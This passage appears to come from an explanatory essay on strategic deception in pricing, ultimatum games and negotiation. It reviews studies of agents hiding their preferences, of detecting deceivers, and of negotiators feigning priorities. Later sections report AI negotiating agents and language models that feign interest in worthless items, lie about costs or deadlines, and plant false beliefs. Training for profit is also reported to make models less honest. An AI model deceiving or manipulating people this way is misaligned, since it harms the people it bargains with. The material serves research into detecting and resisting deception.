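The planning buyer knows how the trusting seller thinks. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose buyers always take the better option, without the simulation's randomness. The apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9, and the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. If he walks to the orange, the seller infers that it is worth at least 9 to him and charges 9. If he walks to the apple, she infers only that the apple is worth at least 1, and her best prices are 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for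 the orange.

| | Walks to the orange | Walks to the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first fruit minus the distance | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Price of the orange afterward | 9 | 4.75 |
| Value of the orange minus its price | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Total | 1 | 4.25 |

He loses 1 by eating the wrong fruit but saves 4.25 on the orange. In general, if the apple is *d* steps away and *d* is small, an orange lover gets 5 − 0.75*d* by bluffing this way and at most 2*d* by being honest. All buyers therefore take the apple when it is less than about 1.8 steps away. In the simulation, planning buyers similarly took the apple, whatever their tastes, when it was up to 2 steps away.

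The planning buyer is also more reluctant than a naive buyer to walk to a distant fruit. With the apple 7 steps away, a naive buyer is equally likely to take either fruit if he values the apple at 7, but the planning buyer has to value it at about 7.5. At 7.3, taking the apple would gain him 0.6 in the first stage, but he usually gives this up so that the apple will be cheaper later. Without randomness, the threshold would rise to about 8.4, probably because the seller would then interpret every choice with certainty.

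The wary seller expects buyers to plan. When the apple is very close, she knows they will take it whichever fruit they prefer, so she ignores the choice and charges the same for both. As the apple gets farther away and bluffing requires a longer walk, she charges more for it after a buyer takes it, but the price rises more slowly than the distance. Once the apple is farther away than the orange, taking it becomes very strong evidence that the buyer prefers it, because planning buyers walk farther only for a fruit they want very much.

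A seller may gain little by being skeptical. In the version without randomness, with the apple 1 step away, a trusting seller earns an average of 5.41 from naive buyers and 4.99 from planning buyers, while a wary seller earns 5.00 from planning buyers. The wary seller no longer believes anything false, but she can't learn anything useful from the planning buyers' choices.

The seller would lose nothing by promising in advance to ignore the first choice. She would still earn 5, and the orange lover would walk to the orange and end up with 5 instead of 4. The promise is worth more to a seller who also makes sales in the first stage, as in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, where buyers turn down early offers to keep later prices low. That seller would do better if she could commit not to use what she learns.

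The most sophisticated buyer anticipates the wary seller but can do little to mislead her. If he walked to a distant fruit he liked, she would assume he wanted it very badly and overcharge him. He therefore behaves much like the planning buyer, adding small ruses mainly when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that, in settings like theirs, each further level of reasoning brings less benefit.

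### Measuring concealment and skepticism

Alon and colleagues did not reward the agents for hiding or doubting anything. Both behaviors arose because the agents maximized their own payoffs. To measure them, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the analysis of London travelers. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

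The measure of skepticism was the divergence between the seller's beliefs about the buyer's tastes before and after his choice. A divergence near zero means she hardly reacted. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is a bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

To measure concealment, they used the mutual information between the buyer's tastes *r* and his choice *a*. This is the average amount that the choice would reveal to an observer who knew exactly how he decides:

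$$I(r;a) = \sum_a p(a)\, D\big(p(r \mid a) \,\|\, p(r)\big)$$

Suppose again that there is no randomness and the apple is 1 step away. Nine in ten naive buyers take it. Seeing a buyer take the apple rules out a tenth of the possible tastes and gives 0.15 bits of information, while seeing one walk to the orange rules out nine tenths and gives 3.32 bits. The average, which is the mutual information between taste and choice, is 0.47 bits. It would be 1 bit if the fruits were equally far away. When planning buyers all take the nearby apple, the mutual information falls to zero, so a wary seller doesn't change her beliefs, but a trusting seller still changes hers by 0.15 bits.

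Mutual information measures how well buyers hide their tastes, but not whether they mislead the seller. If the fruits were equally far away and buyers always took the one they liked less, mutual information would be as high as for honest buyers, yet a trusting seller would be completely fooled. Alon and colleagues also measured the divergence between the buyer's actual behavior and the behavior the seller expects. If the seller expects a buyer with certain tastes to take the apple 10 percent of the time and he takes it 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 2.5 bits. In the simulation, this divergence was large when a trusting seller faced a planning buyer, and much smaller when a wary seller faced the most sophisticated buyer.

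### If the seller were a helper

The seller in this game cares only about the price she gets. Alon and colleagues stress that reasoning about an observer's beliefs leads to deception only when there is a conflict of interest. If the seller were instead a helper giving the buyer a free fruit, he would want her to know which one he preferred.

The conflict returns when a helper serves several people, but they have reason to exaggerate their desires rather than hide them. A buyer hides how much he wants something to lower its price, whereas A, in the first section, exaggerated how much she wanted something to get more help. The helper should therefore doubt signs of eagerness, but it can treat reluctance as strong evidence, which a seller cannot. If A would gain 2 by convincing the helper that she badly wants apples, she will walk up to 2 steps farther for an apple than it is worth to her. A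 trusting helper who sees her walk 7 steps infers that the apple is worth at least 7 to her, but a wary one infers only that it is worth at least 5. If she refuses to walk 3 steps, the wary helper can infer that the apple is worth less than 1 to her.

Fooling a helper can also do more harm than fooling a seller. The orange lover's bluff moves 4.25 from the seller to him, and their combined payoff falls only by the 1 he wastes on the wrong fruit. If A fools a helper, she may take help from someone who values it far more. Too much skepticism is also worse in a helper, because ignoring an honest sign of need leaves someone without help, while a seller who ignores an honest sign of desire loses some revenue.

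### People who know that a model will set their price

Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, tested whether people can manipulate a seller's inference. They first paid 804 Americans a fixed amount to complete two surveys, one about their attitude to risk and one asking them to rate film genres. The same people then chose whether to buy a lottery ticket at a range of prices. The ticket had a 50 percent chance of winning £5. The researchers used these data to build two pricing models, one for each survey. About 600 new participants then took one of the surveys, knowing that a statistical model would use their answers to set the price of a ticket. The ticket cost £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09, depending on their answers.

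The new participants' answers differed significantly from the earlier ones on seven of the ten risk questions but on only two of the ten film questions. For example, they were more likely to say they would give up large gains to keep an investment safe. Their risk answers lowered the model's estimate of what they would pay, but their film answers did not, probably because few people can guess what a taste for crime films implies about lottery tickets.

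Even in the risk survey, people sometimes shifted their answers in the wrong direction. They said they expected their incomes to grow, which in the earlier data was associated with a willingness to pay more. This did them no harm, but only because the final model didn't use that question. The study also compared different groups of people, and only the earlier group was representative of the US population, although the researchers adjusted their main comparisons for age and gender.

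Participants could also pay £0.10 to hide their answers and get the standard price of £1.85. Bó and colleagues expected people to do this more often in the film survey, where manipulation was harder, but they did it more often in the risk survey. Those who rated films may not have suspected that their ratings affected the price.

Lying in a survey takes no effort, but walking to the wrong fruit does. Bó and colleagues describe an experiment by Hillenbrand and Hippel that is closer to the simulation. Buyers knew that a seller could learn from their searches, and some ended up with a product that suited them less well in exchange for a possibly lower price. Bó and colleagues also cite a theoretical model by Bonatti and Cisternas, in which pricing based on past purchases harms naive consumers but benefits those who understand the system and can see their own scores.

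### When suspicion backfires

The wary seller assumes that every buyer is planning to mislead her, so she will misread a naive one. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, studied this kind of mistake in a 12-round version of the ultimatum game, which Treiman and colleagues also used. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money.

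A simple sender has a minimum it wants to keep. It starts by offering almost nothing, raises its offer after each rejection until it reaches its limit, and stops raising it once the receiver accepts. A random sender offers any amount and ignores the receiver's responses. A trusting receiver can usually tell the two apart from the first offer. It rejects a simple sender's offers until they improve, but accepts a random sender's, since rejecting them doesn't lead to better ones.

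A deceptive sender exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4. A simple sender would almost never do that, so the trusting receiver decides the sender is random. The deceptive sender then offers as little as it can for the rest of the game. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence.

A suspicious receiver knows this trick and rejects low offers to trick the sender into thinking it is hard to please, so it gets a larger share than a trusting receiver would. But its suspicion hurts it when the sender is not deceptive. It took five rounds on average to recognize a truly random sender, while the trusting receiver took two.

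The suspicious receiver did worse still against simple senders. It considered only two possibilities, a deceptive sender and a random one. Since an opening offer of almost nothing didn't fit a deceptive sender, it concluded that the sender was random and accepted most offers. The simple sender would have offered more after a rejection, but the receiver never found this out. If six rejections would have raised the offer to 0.5, the receiver could have earned 3 units over the 12 rounds, compared with 1.2 from accepting 0.1 every time.

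Alon and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism for paranoia, in which people read hostile plans into innocent behavior and avoid anything that might prove them wrong. The simulation supports the claim about avoidance better than the claim about hostile plans. The receiver lost money because it had stopped considering that a sender might be simple, and it treated the simple sender as random, not hostile. When the researchers made all the strategic agents' choices much more erratic, the suspicious receiver attributed a random sender's offers to accident instead of deceit.

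The researchers suggest that an observer could avoid the mistake by keeping several possibilities in mind, including that the other party is naive, or by becoming less suspicious as evidence of honesty builds up. They also propose an experiment in which people with and without persecutory delusions would play against partners who vary in sophistication.

Some evidence suggests that people can adjust in this way. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 553 people for games similar to rock-paper-scissors. Some of them played against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead, with the level fixed for 40 rounds at a time. About 80 percent of these participants adapted successfully to all three levels, although they scored lower against programs that reasoned further ahead. But they only had to predict the next move, and they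 learned after each round whether they had succeeded, whereas a helper that refuses someone in need may never learn that the need was real.

### Noticing deception without understanding it

Deeper reasoning also quickly becomes impractical. If an agent considers five types of opponent at every level, it must solve 5 planning problems to reason one level deep and 125 to reason three levels deep. Exact planning of this kind is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient method for it is known. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of only 1.6 levels. However deeply an agent reasons, an opponent who reasons one level deeper can exploit it.

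In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent can instead look for behavior that fits none of the types it knows. They call the method ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), after the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, a framework for planning around other agents' hidden beliefs. They tested it in the 12-round ultimatum game. Without it, the deceptive sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the trusting receiver expected.

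The method simulates how each known type of sender would play and makes two checks. The first tests whether the offers look typical. For senders whose offers depend on what happened earlier, the receiver compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a program for shrinking files, and compares the result with compressed sequences from the simulations. Repetitive sequences shrink more, so the receiver can detect a supposedly random sender that makes the same low offer every round. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with the range it would expect from each type.

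The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. If no type is left, it rejects every later offer, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. This costs both the receiver and the sender money, so a sender who foresees it has a reason to behave better.

The deceptive sender in the tests knew exactly how the checks worked and still pretended to be random. But it could keep up the pretense only by acting more like a random sender, which meant varying its offers and letting the receiver earn a plausible amount. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

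The ratio can fall even when the receiver earns less. If the two sides went from earning 8 and 2 to earning 2 and 1, the ratio would halve and both would be worse off. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found that some cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. None was best against every sender. Strict settings also caused false alarms with truly random senders. Their offers average half a unit, so the receiver lost about that much in every round after a false alarm.

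In a second game, one side's gain was the other's loss, so a grim trigger made no sense. Instead, a player who detected something odd switched to the strategy with the best worst case. Before the switch, a more sophisticated opponent had been taking 2 points from that player in each round. Afterward, both got 0.

A grim trigger is also a poor choice for a helper, since it would cut off the people the helper serves, sometimes over a false alarm. A helper that notices something odd could instead go back to what it believed before it started watching. The deceiver would lose what it gained by pretending, and an honest person who behaves unusually would still get the help an average person gets.

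### Choosing what to watch

Much recent research has improved the deceiver instead of the observer. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes deceptive reinforcement learning as the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning. In deceptive reinforcement learning, an agent learns to behave in ways that resist or mislead inference. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), an adversary tries to pick out the most important agent from a group that includes decoys. The adversary always succeeded without deception, but with enough deception, every inference method tested rated at least one decoy above the real target.

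Hiding a preference may take only a small sacrifice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a radar that deliberately performs slightly worse than it could. Its behavior then barely satisfies the conditions an adversary would use to recognize that the radar is maximizing a utility function.

Observers in such work are often naive. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) explicitly assumes that the observer doesn't know the agent may be trying to trick her. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer that can learn over repeated encounters, which makes the same trick harder to reuse.

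An observer may also be able to choose which interactions it watches. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that watching an agent repeatedly against one fixed opponent reveals its preferences only in that interaction. In the paper's experiments, observers that chose which interactions to watch recovered rewards better and made better strategic decisions.

The seller in the fruit market could do something similar by moving the fruit, an idea that Alon and colleagues leave for future work. When the apple is 1 step away, all planning buyers take it, so she learns nothing. Suppose she puts both fruits 5 steps away, again with no randomness. A planning buyer who values the orange at more than 6.25 now does best to take it, even if a trusting seller will charge him more for it afterward. Buyers with milder preferences may still take either fruit, but when someone takes the orange,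 she can at least rule out a strong preference for the apple.

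## Negotiators who pretend to want what they plan to give up

The orange lover in the fruit market had to eat an apple to hide his preference. A negotiator can mislead with less sacrifice by demanding something she doesn't want and giving it up before the deal is final.

Suppose A and B are dividing a hat, a book and a ball. The items are worth 8, 2 and 0 to A, and 4, 2 and 4 to B. If A is honest, she takes the hat and B takes the rest. But she could demand the ball as well as the hat, and then "concede" the ball in return for the book. If B wants a fair deal and thinks she has given up something she valued, he may agree.

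| | A gets | B gets | Worth to A | Worth to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is honest | hat | book and ball | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| A feigns interest in the ball and B gives her the book | hat and book | ball | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| A feigns interest in the ball and B lets her have it | ball | hat and book | 0 | 6 | 6 |

When the trick works, B gives up 2 in value in return for a concession that A loses nothing by making. Their total stays at 14 only because the book is worth the same to both. If it were worth more to B, the trick would also reduce the total.

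A's risk is that B will take her at her word. He likes the hat as much as the ball, so he might offer her the ball and ask for the hat and the book. If she can't back out without exposing the lie, she gets nothing of value. Since honesty gives her 8, faking gives her more on average only if the chance of this is below 20 percent.

A can mislead B by falsely telling him that the ball matters to her. She can also mislead him without saying anything about its value, by demanding the ball and then trading it away. B infers her preferences from her behavior only in the second case.

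### False claims and misleading trades

*A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) studies issues on which both sides want the same outcome. For example, an employer and a new hire may both want her to work in Denver. If she realizes this first, she can pretend to prefer Boston and ask for a higher salary in exchange for accepting Denver.

In a laboratory study, participants pretended to want what they planned to give up in 28 percent of negotiations. They were more likely to do this if they had individualistic motives, and less likely if both sides realized that they agreed. Some misstated what they wanted, while others hid their interest when the other person offered it. The tactic led to favorable outcomes, but how much negotiators aimed for predicted these outcomes best, so ambition may explain part of the apparent benefit.

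In *Sweet Little Lies*, Olekalns, Kulik and Chew counted false claims and misleading trades separately. They had 120 students negotiate a nine-issue employment contract in pairs. Each person had one issue that was worth no points: job assignment for employers and contract length for employees. They transcribed the negotiations and looked at every mention of these issues. An employee made a false claim if she said that contract length was very important to her, and a misleading trade if she accepted a two-year contract on condition that the employer paid 80 percent of her moving expenses.

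Negotiations contained an average of 0.64 false claims and 0.95 misleading trades. Negotiators who made more misleading trades earned higher profits, but those who made more false claims did not earn significantly more. The extra profit came from issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, where trades are most useful.

This suggests that misleading behavior works better than lying, but the evidence is only correlational. Skilled negotiators may make more trades of every kind. The researchers also classified any trade involving a worthless issue as deceptive, although trading something you don't need for something you do is ordinary good bargaining. The transcripts cannot show whether a negotiator meant the trade to look like a sacrifice.

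### Pretending to want the same things

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out which false priorities would benefit a negotiator most while still making the deal look fair. They assume that each side ranks the issues and that the liar already knows the other side's ranking. If the issues come in equal amounts, her best lie is to claim the same ranking as the other side. Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie, because it makes every gain for one side look like a loss for the other. People often assume this about negotiations already, so they are inclined to believe the lie.

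In the paper's introductory example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each fruit is worth $5 to him, while she values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him everything else, so each gets $20 worth of fruit. If she claims to like all fruit equally, she can take the three apples and leave him the three oranges. Each then seems to get $15 worth, but her apples are worth $30 to her.

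The man loses $5, but the sum rises from $40 to $45 because an apple goes to the person who values it more. The same lie can reduce the sum. Suppose there are five divisible issues, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points to each side, and the two sides rank them in opposite orders. An honest deal gives each side 10.5 points. With the fixed-pie lie, the liar can get 12.75 and the other side gets 7.5, so the sum falls from 21 to 20.25.

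To test whether people would believe the lie, Gratch and colleagues showed 75 online participants a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit and asked them to imagine taking part. The dialogue always ended with the same offer, but the opponent's statements differed.

| | Accepted the offer | Rated fairness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent claimed the same preferences | 88% | 3.73 |
| Opponent stated true preferences | 58% | 2.81 |
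| Opponent stated no preferences | 56% | 3.04 |

Participants judged the offer partly by what they thought the opponent was getting. But the opponent misled them with statements rather than behavior, and the participants had nothing at stake. The honest opponent also made the same greedy offer as the liar, although an honest negotiator who wanted a deal would probably have offered more.

The lie also worked in live negotiations. In *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017) found that a computer agent using it won more points from people while seeming fair and honest. When the researchers tested how far such agents could push, the agents still gained points but left people dissatisfied. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch examined a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and found that dishonest people won in the way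 the theory describes.

### Are cooperative people easier targets?

The evidence is mixed on whether accommodating negotiators invite exploitation. Olekalns and colleagues told some pairs to show empathy and build a relationship, and others to be firm and get the best deal for themselves. Misleading trades were more common in mixed-sex pairs when they were told to accommodate, but less common in all-female pairs. The instructions made little difference in all-male pairs.

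Both members of a pair got the same instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether people exploited an accommodating partner or behaved differently because they had been told to accommodate. It also had only about ten pairs for each combination of gender and instructions. Among accommodating negotiators, false claims were more common in mixed-sex pairs when trust was low, but more common in all-female pairs when trust was high.

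*Social motives and strategic misrepresentation in social decision making* (2004) reports four experiments that suggest the opposite. Participants could give true or false information about payoffs to someone whose decision would affect them both. They gave more false information to competitive decision makers than to cooperative ones, and this difference was largest among participants who generally cared about others. Some of the lies could trick a competitive person into hurting himself. If he is likely to choose whatever is worst for you, you can benefit by telling him that you most fear the option you actually like best.

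According to *When negotiators with honest reputations are less (and more) likely to be deceived* (2020), people were less likely to deceive a negotiator known to be honest than one known to be friendly or skilled. They expected to feel guiltier about lying to an honest person, and they expected honesty in return if they told the truth. But the reputation stopped protecting negotiators, and even backfired, when they turned out not to deserve it, especially with partners who did not usually lie.

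### Agents that learned to feign interest

Negotiating programs have also learned to feign interest in items they plan to give up. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which pairs of online workers divided books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, and the full set was worth 10 points to each. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate what people wrote. They then had it negotiate with a fixed copy of itself, using reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever earned it more points.

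They also had it plan each message. It generated ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score. Nobody programmed it to deceive, but it would demand an item that was worthless to it if simulated conversations that began with that demand tended to score well.

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their agents feigned interest in a worthless item and later conceded it, but they give no count and only one sample dialogue. In that dialogue, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. The agent asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The person agreed, and the agent got 10 points to the person's 6.

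The agent demanded books it had no use for and then gave them up. An honest agent could have proposed the same deal at the start by asking for the hats and offering the rest, so the dialogue doesn't show that pretending gained the agent anything. Lewis and colleagues also don't report whether the trained agents demanded worthless items more often than the imitation agent did, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from training.

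The agent that used both reinforcement learning and planning beat the imitation agent by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people, who didn't know they were negotiating with a machine, it did much less well:

| | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Reached a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Agent with reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

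People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an uncompromising opponent. Their refusals kept the tougher agent from scoring higher than the imitation agent, but people's own scores fell too. Lewis and colleagues blame aggressive tactics in general, including the agent's repetition of the same demand, so these scores do not measure the effect of feigned interest.

### Language models and false priorities

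Language models can now bargain without special training, and they often make false statements when they do. *PieArena* (2026) found that lying was often more common in negotiations over price alone than in those over several issues. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 46.8 percent with price alone and 6.4 percent with several issues. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 50.4 and 23.3 percent. *PieArena* explains that price negotiators rely mostly on claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency and offers from rivals.

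False priorities require several issues, so the lower figures are the relevant ones here. They may mean that models are more honest in such negotiations, but a count of lies could also miss misleading offers. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example of how much such a count can miss. Two models represent countries negotiating over a shared river, with these private priorities:

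| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 5 | 2 |
| Hydropower | 1 | 4 |
| Fishing rights | 1 | 2 |
| Seasonal flexibility | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 |

The researchers told country A's model to deceive. It led country B to believe that hydropower was A's central concern, and A ended up with the higher score. The conversation scored only 0.2 on a measure that counts falsehoods, because A phrased things cautiously and did not openly contradict itself, but it scored 0.72 on a measure of how wrong B's beliefs were. This is a clear case of false priority, but it is a single example from a model told to deceive. No study seems to have counted how often current models demand something they don't value and then trade it away without being told to.

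Training a model to get better deals can make it less honest. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both buyer and seller before any such training. The seller called $1.95 a fair price, though it would have accepted $1.29. After training for profit, models bargained better but less honestly. When buyer and seller were trained together, the buyer's skepticism did not keep the seller in check. Sellers did better, and the total welfare of both sides fell below what untrained models had achieved. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers optimized for their own payoff came to invent deadlines and make false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it.

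These experiments measured false statements in price negotiations but not feigned concessions. Training for profit might encourage those too, as Lewis and colleagues believed it had in their agents.

### Pleading hardship

A negotiator can also feign need to win concessions. A plea in a chat takes the sender almost no effort, unlike a display that uses up a chick's energy. In tests of language models, *EQ-Negotiator* (2025) instructs models playing debtors to exaggerate their hardships, play the victim or make promises they can't keep, to get more time or a smaller bill from a model playing the creditor.

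Models do not always believe these pleas. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models different personalities in a game between a buyer and a seller, including a "desperate" one that amplifies hardship to win sympathy. One seller planned to open at 80 units of the game's currency and act desperate. In one entry from the buyers' recorded reasoning, the model dismissed the appeal as a tactic and recommended a low offer. In another, the model took the seller's distress as a sign that the seller really could not go lower.

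*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) comes closest to testing whether generous models lose more. One model is told it has won $100 in a lottery. Another, acting as a fundraiser, tries to persuade it to donate to either one person in need or a group of people in a humanitarian crisis. The paper ranks fifteen models by how they did as the lottery winner.

But the fundraiser invents the story in both cases, so a model that gives more may be more generous without being any worse at detecting false pleas. To measure how much models lose to false pleas, researchers would have to give some fundraisers a real need within the game and others none, then compare how much each group receives. No study seems to have done this, so whether accommodating models lose more is unknown.

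The fundraiser's instructions also forbid deception, though they invite the fundraiser to make up the person's circumstances. Both versions include the ban on deception, so comparing them cannot show whether it makes fundraisers more honest.

Researchers are also studying how emotional language affects bargaining more generally. *EmoDistill* (2026) trains small models to choose an emotion that suits the state of the negotiation and turn it into a bargaining move. Just telling a model to act angry can lead to vague politeness or premature concessions. According to *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), it is still unclear whether giving models emotions makes manipulation easier.

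### Testing a claimed priority

A negotiator who suspects a false priority can offer the other side what it claims to want. In the fruit example, Gratch and colleagues suggest that the man propose the reverse deal, in which he takes the apples and she takes the oranges. That deal is worth nothing to her, but she has claimed to like all fruit equally, so she must either accept it or go back on what she said.

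B could do something similar by letting A choose between two packages that are worth the same to him. She can have either the hat or the ball, and he gets the other two items, which are worth 6 to him in either case. A will choose the hat, because the ball is worth nothing to her. If she refuses both packages and still wants something in return for giving up the ball, B at least knows that she wouldn't take the ball in place of the hat. This protects him only if there are two packages he values about equally. Gratch and colleagues did not test the reverse offer, and no experiment seems to have measured how well either kind of offer protects people from false priorities.

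B can also check whether A's behavior is consistent over time. If A was free to keep the ball but swapped it for the book, she must value the book at least as much. But an honest negotiator might make the same swap if she thought B would never let her have the ball. Johnson and Gratch (2020) note in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* that such compromises can confuse programs that infer priorities from offers.

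The tested program estimates how much a negotiator values an issue by dividing what she claims for herself by what she leaves the other side. If she asks for eight vacation days out of ten and leaves two, the ratio is 4. If she later asks for only five, it falls to 1. A false demand therefore raises the estimate, and only the later concession lowers it. By then, she may already have received something in return for conceding.

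Johnson and Gratch tested this program in salary negotiations with 232 people. It inferred people's priorities more accurately when it used their offers as well as their statements, but this did not lead to better deals. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models. Models that had information about the other side's preferences often identified its priorities early, but were limited in how well they used this knowledge in bargaining. Neither study set out to test deliberately false priorities, which would make the task harder.

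Nazari and Gratch found that deceptive people give off signals an algorithm could use to detect them. This makes a defense possible, but it doesn't show how much a warning would help the person being deceived.

In repeated negotiations, liars also risk their reputations. Gratch and colleagues point out that if a company claims different priorities to different customers, the customers can compare what they were told. The dissatisfaction that Nazari and colleagues observed could drive people away even if they never discover the lie. Professional rules may do little more to deter such lies, at least for lawyers. Gratch and colleagues note that the American Bar Association forbids lawyers to misrepresent facts but does not count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts.

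Researchers have begun to study trust between language models that negotiate repeatedly. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gives each model private priorities over five issues and finds a gap between trust and agreement. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a framework for making interactions between models verifiable. Even a reliable record that A demanded the ball and later traded it for the book would not prove how much she valued the ball.
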